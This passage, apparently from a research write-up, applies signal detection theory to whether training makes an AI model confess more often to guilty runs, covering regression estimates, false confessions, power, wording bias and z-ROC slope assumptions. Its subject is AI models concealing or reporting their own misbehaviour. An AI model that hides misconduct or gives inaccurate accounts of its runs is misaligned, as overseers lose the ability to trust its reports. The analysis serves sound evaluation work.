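|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | −0.70 | −0.87 to −0.52 | −c before training |
| $\beta_G$ | 1.90 | 1.56 to 2.24 | d′ before training |
| $\beta_T$ | 0.92 | 0.69 to 1.15 | Shift towards confessing |
| $\beta_{GT}$ | 0.22 | −0.24 to 0.69 | Change in d′ |

The shift towards confessing is clear, but discrimination may have improved substantially, stayed the same or fallen slightly. If only the criterion had moved, raising the hit rate to 90% would have produced about 54 false confessions. The observed number was 40, and the difference is small enough to be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase in d′ of this size, the evaluator would need about 1,700 runs in each of the four groups.

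There are four rates and four coefficients, so anyone can reproduce these estimates by hand from the formulas for d′ and c. The regression is useful because it also provides intervals and allows further terms. If half of the questions have reversed wording, the outcome should be whether the model confessed, whether it did so by answering "yes" or "no". A term coded +1 when "yes" is the confession and −1 when "no" is the confession then measures the model's bias toward answering "yes". When several runs come from the same task, the evaluator can avoid treating them as independent evidence by adding a term for each task or using intervals that account for the grouping.

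The conclusion still depends on the assumption that the evidence varies equally in guilty and innocent runs. If the z-ROC slope were 0.7, within the range that Cacioli first found for small models answering factual questions, $d_a$ would rise from 1.63 to 2.17. The interval for that change runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the same 800 reports would count as evidence that discrimination had improved. With a slope of 1.3, $d_a$ would fall slightly, from 2.06 to 2.05. To estimate the slope, the evaluator could collect six-point ratings and fit an ordered probit model, which estimates a separate spread of the evidence for guilty runs together with the change in discrimination.
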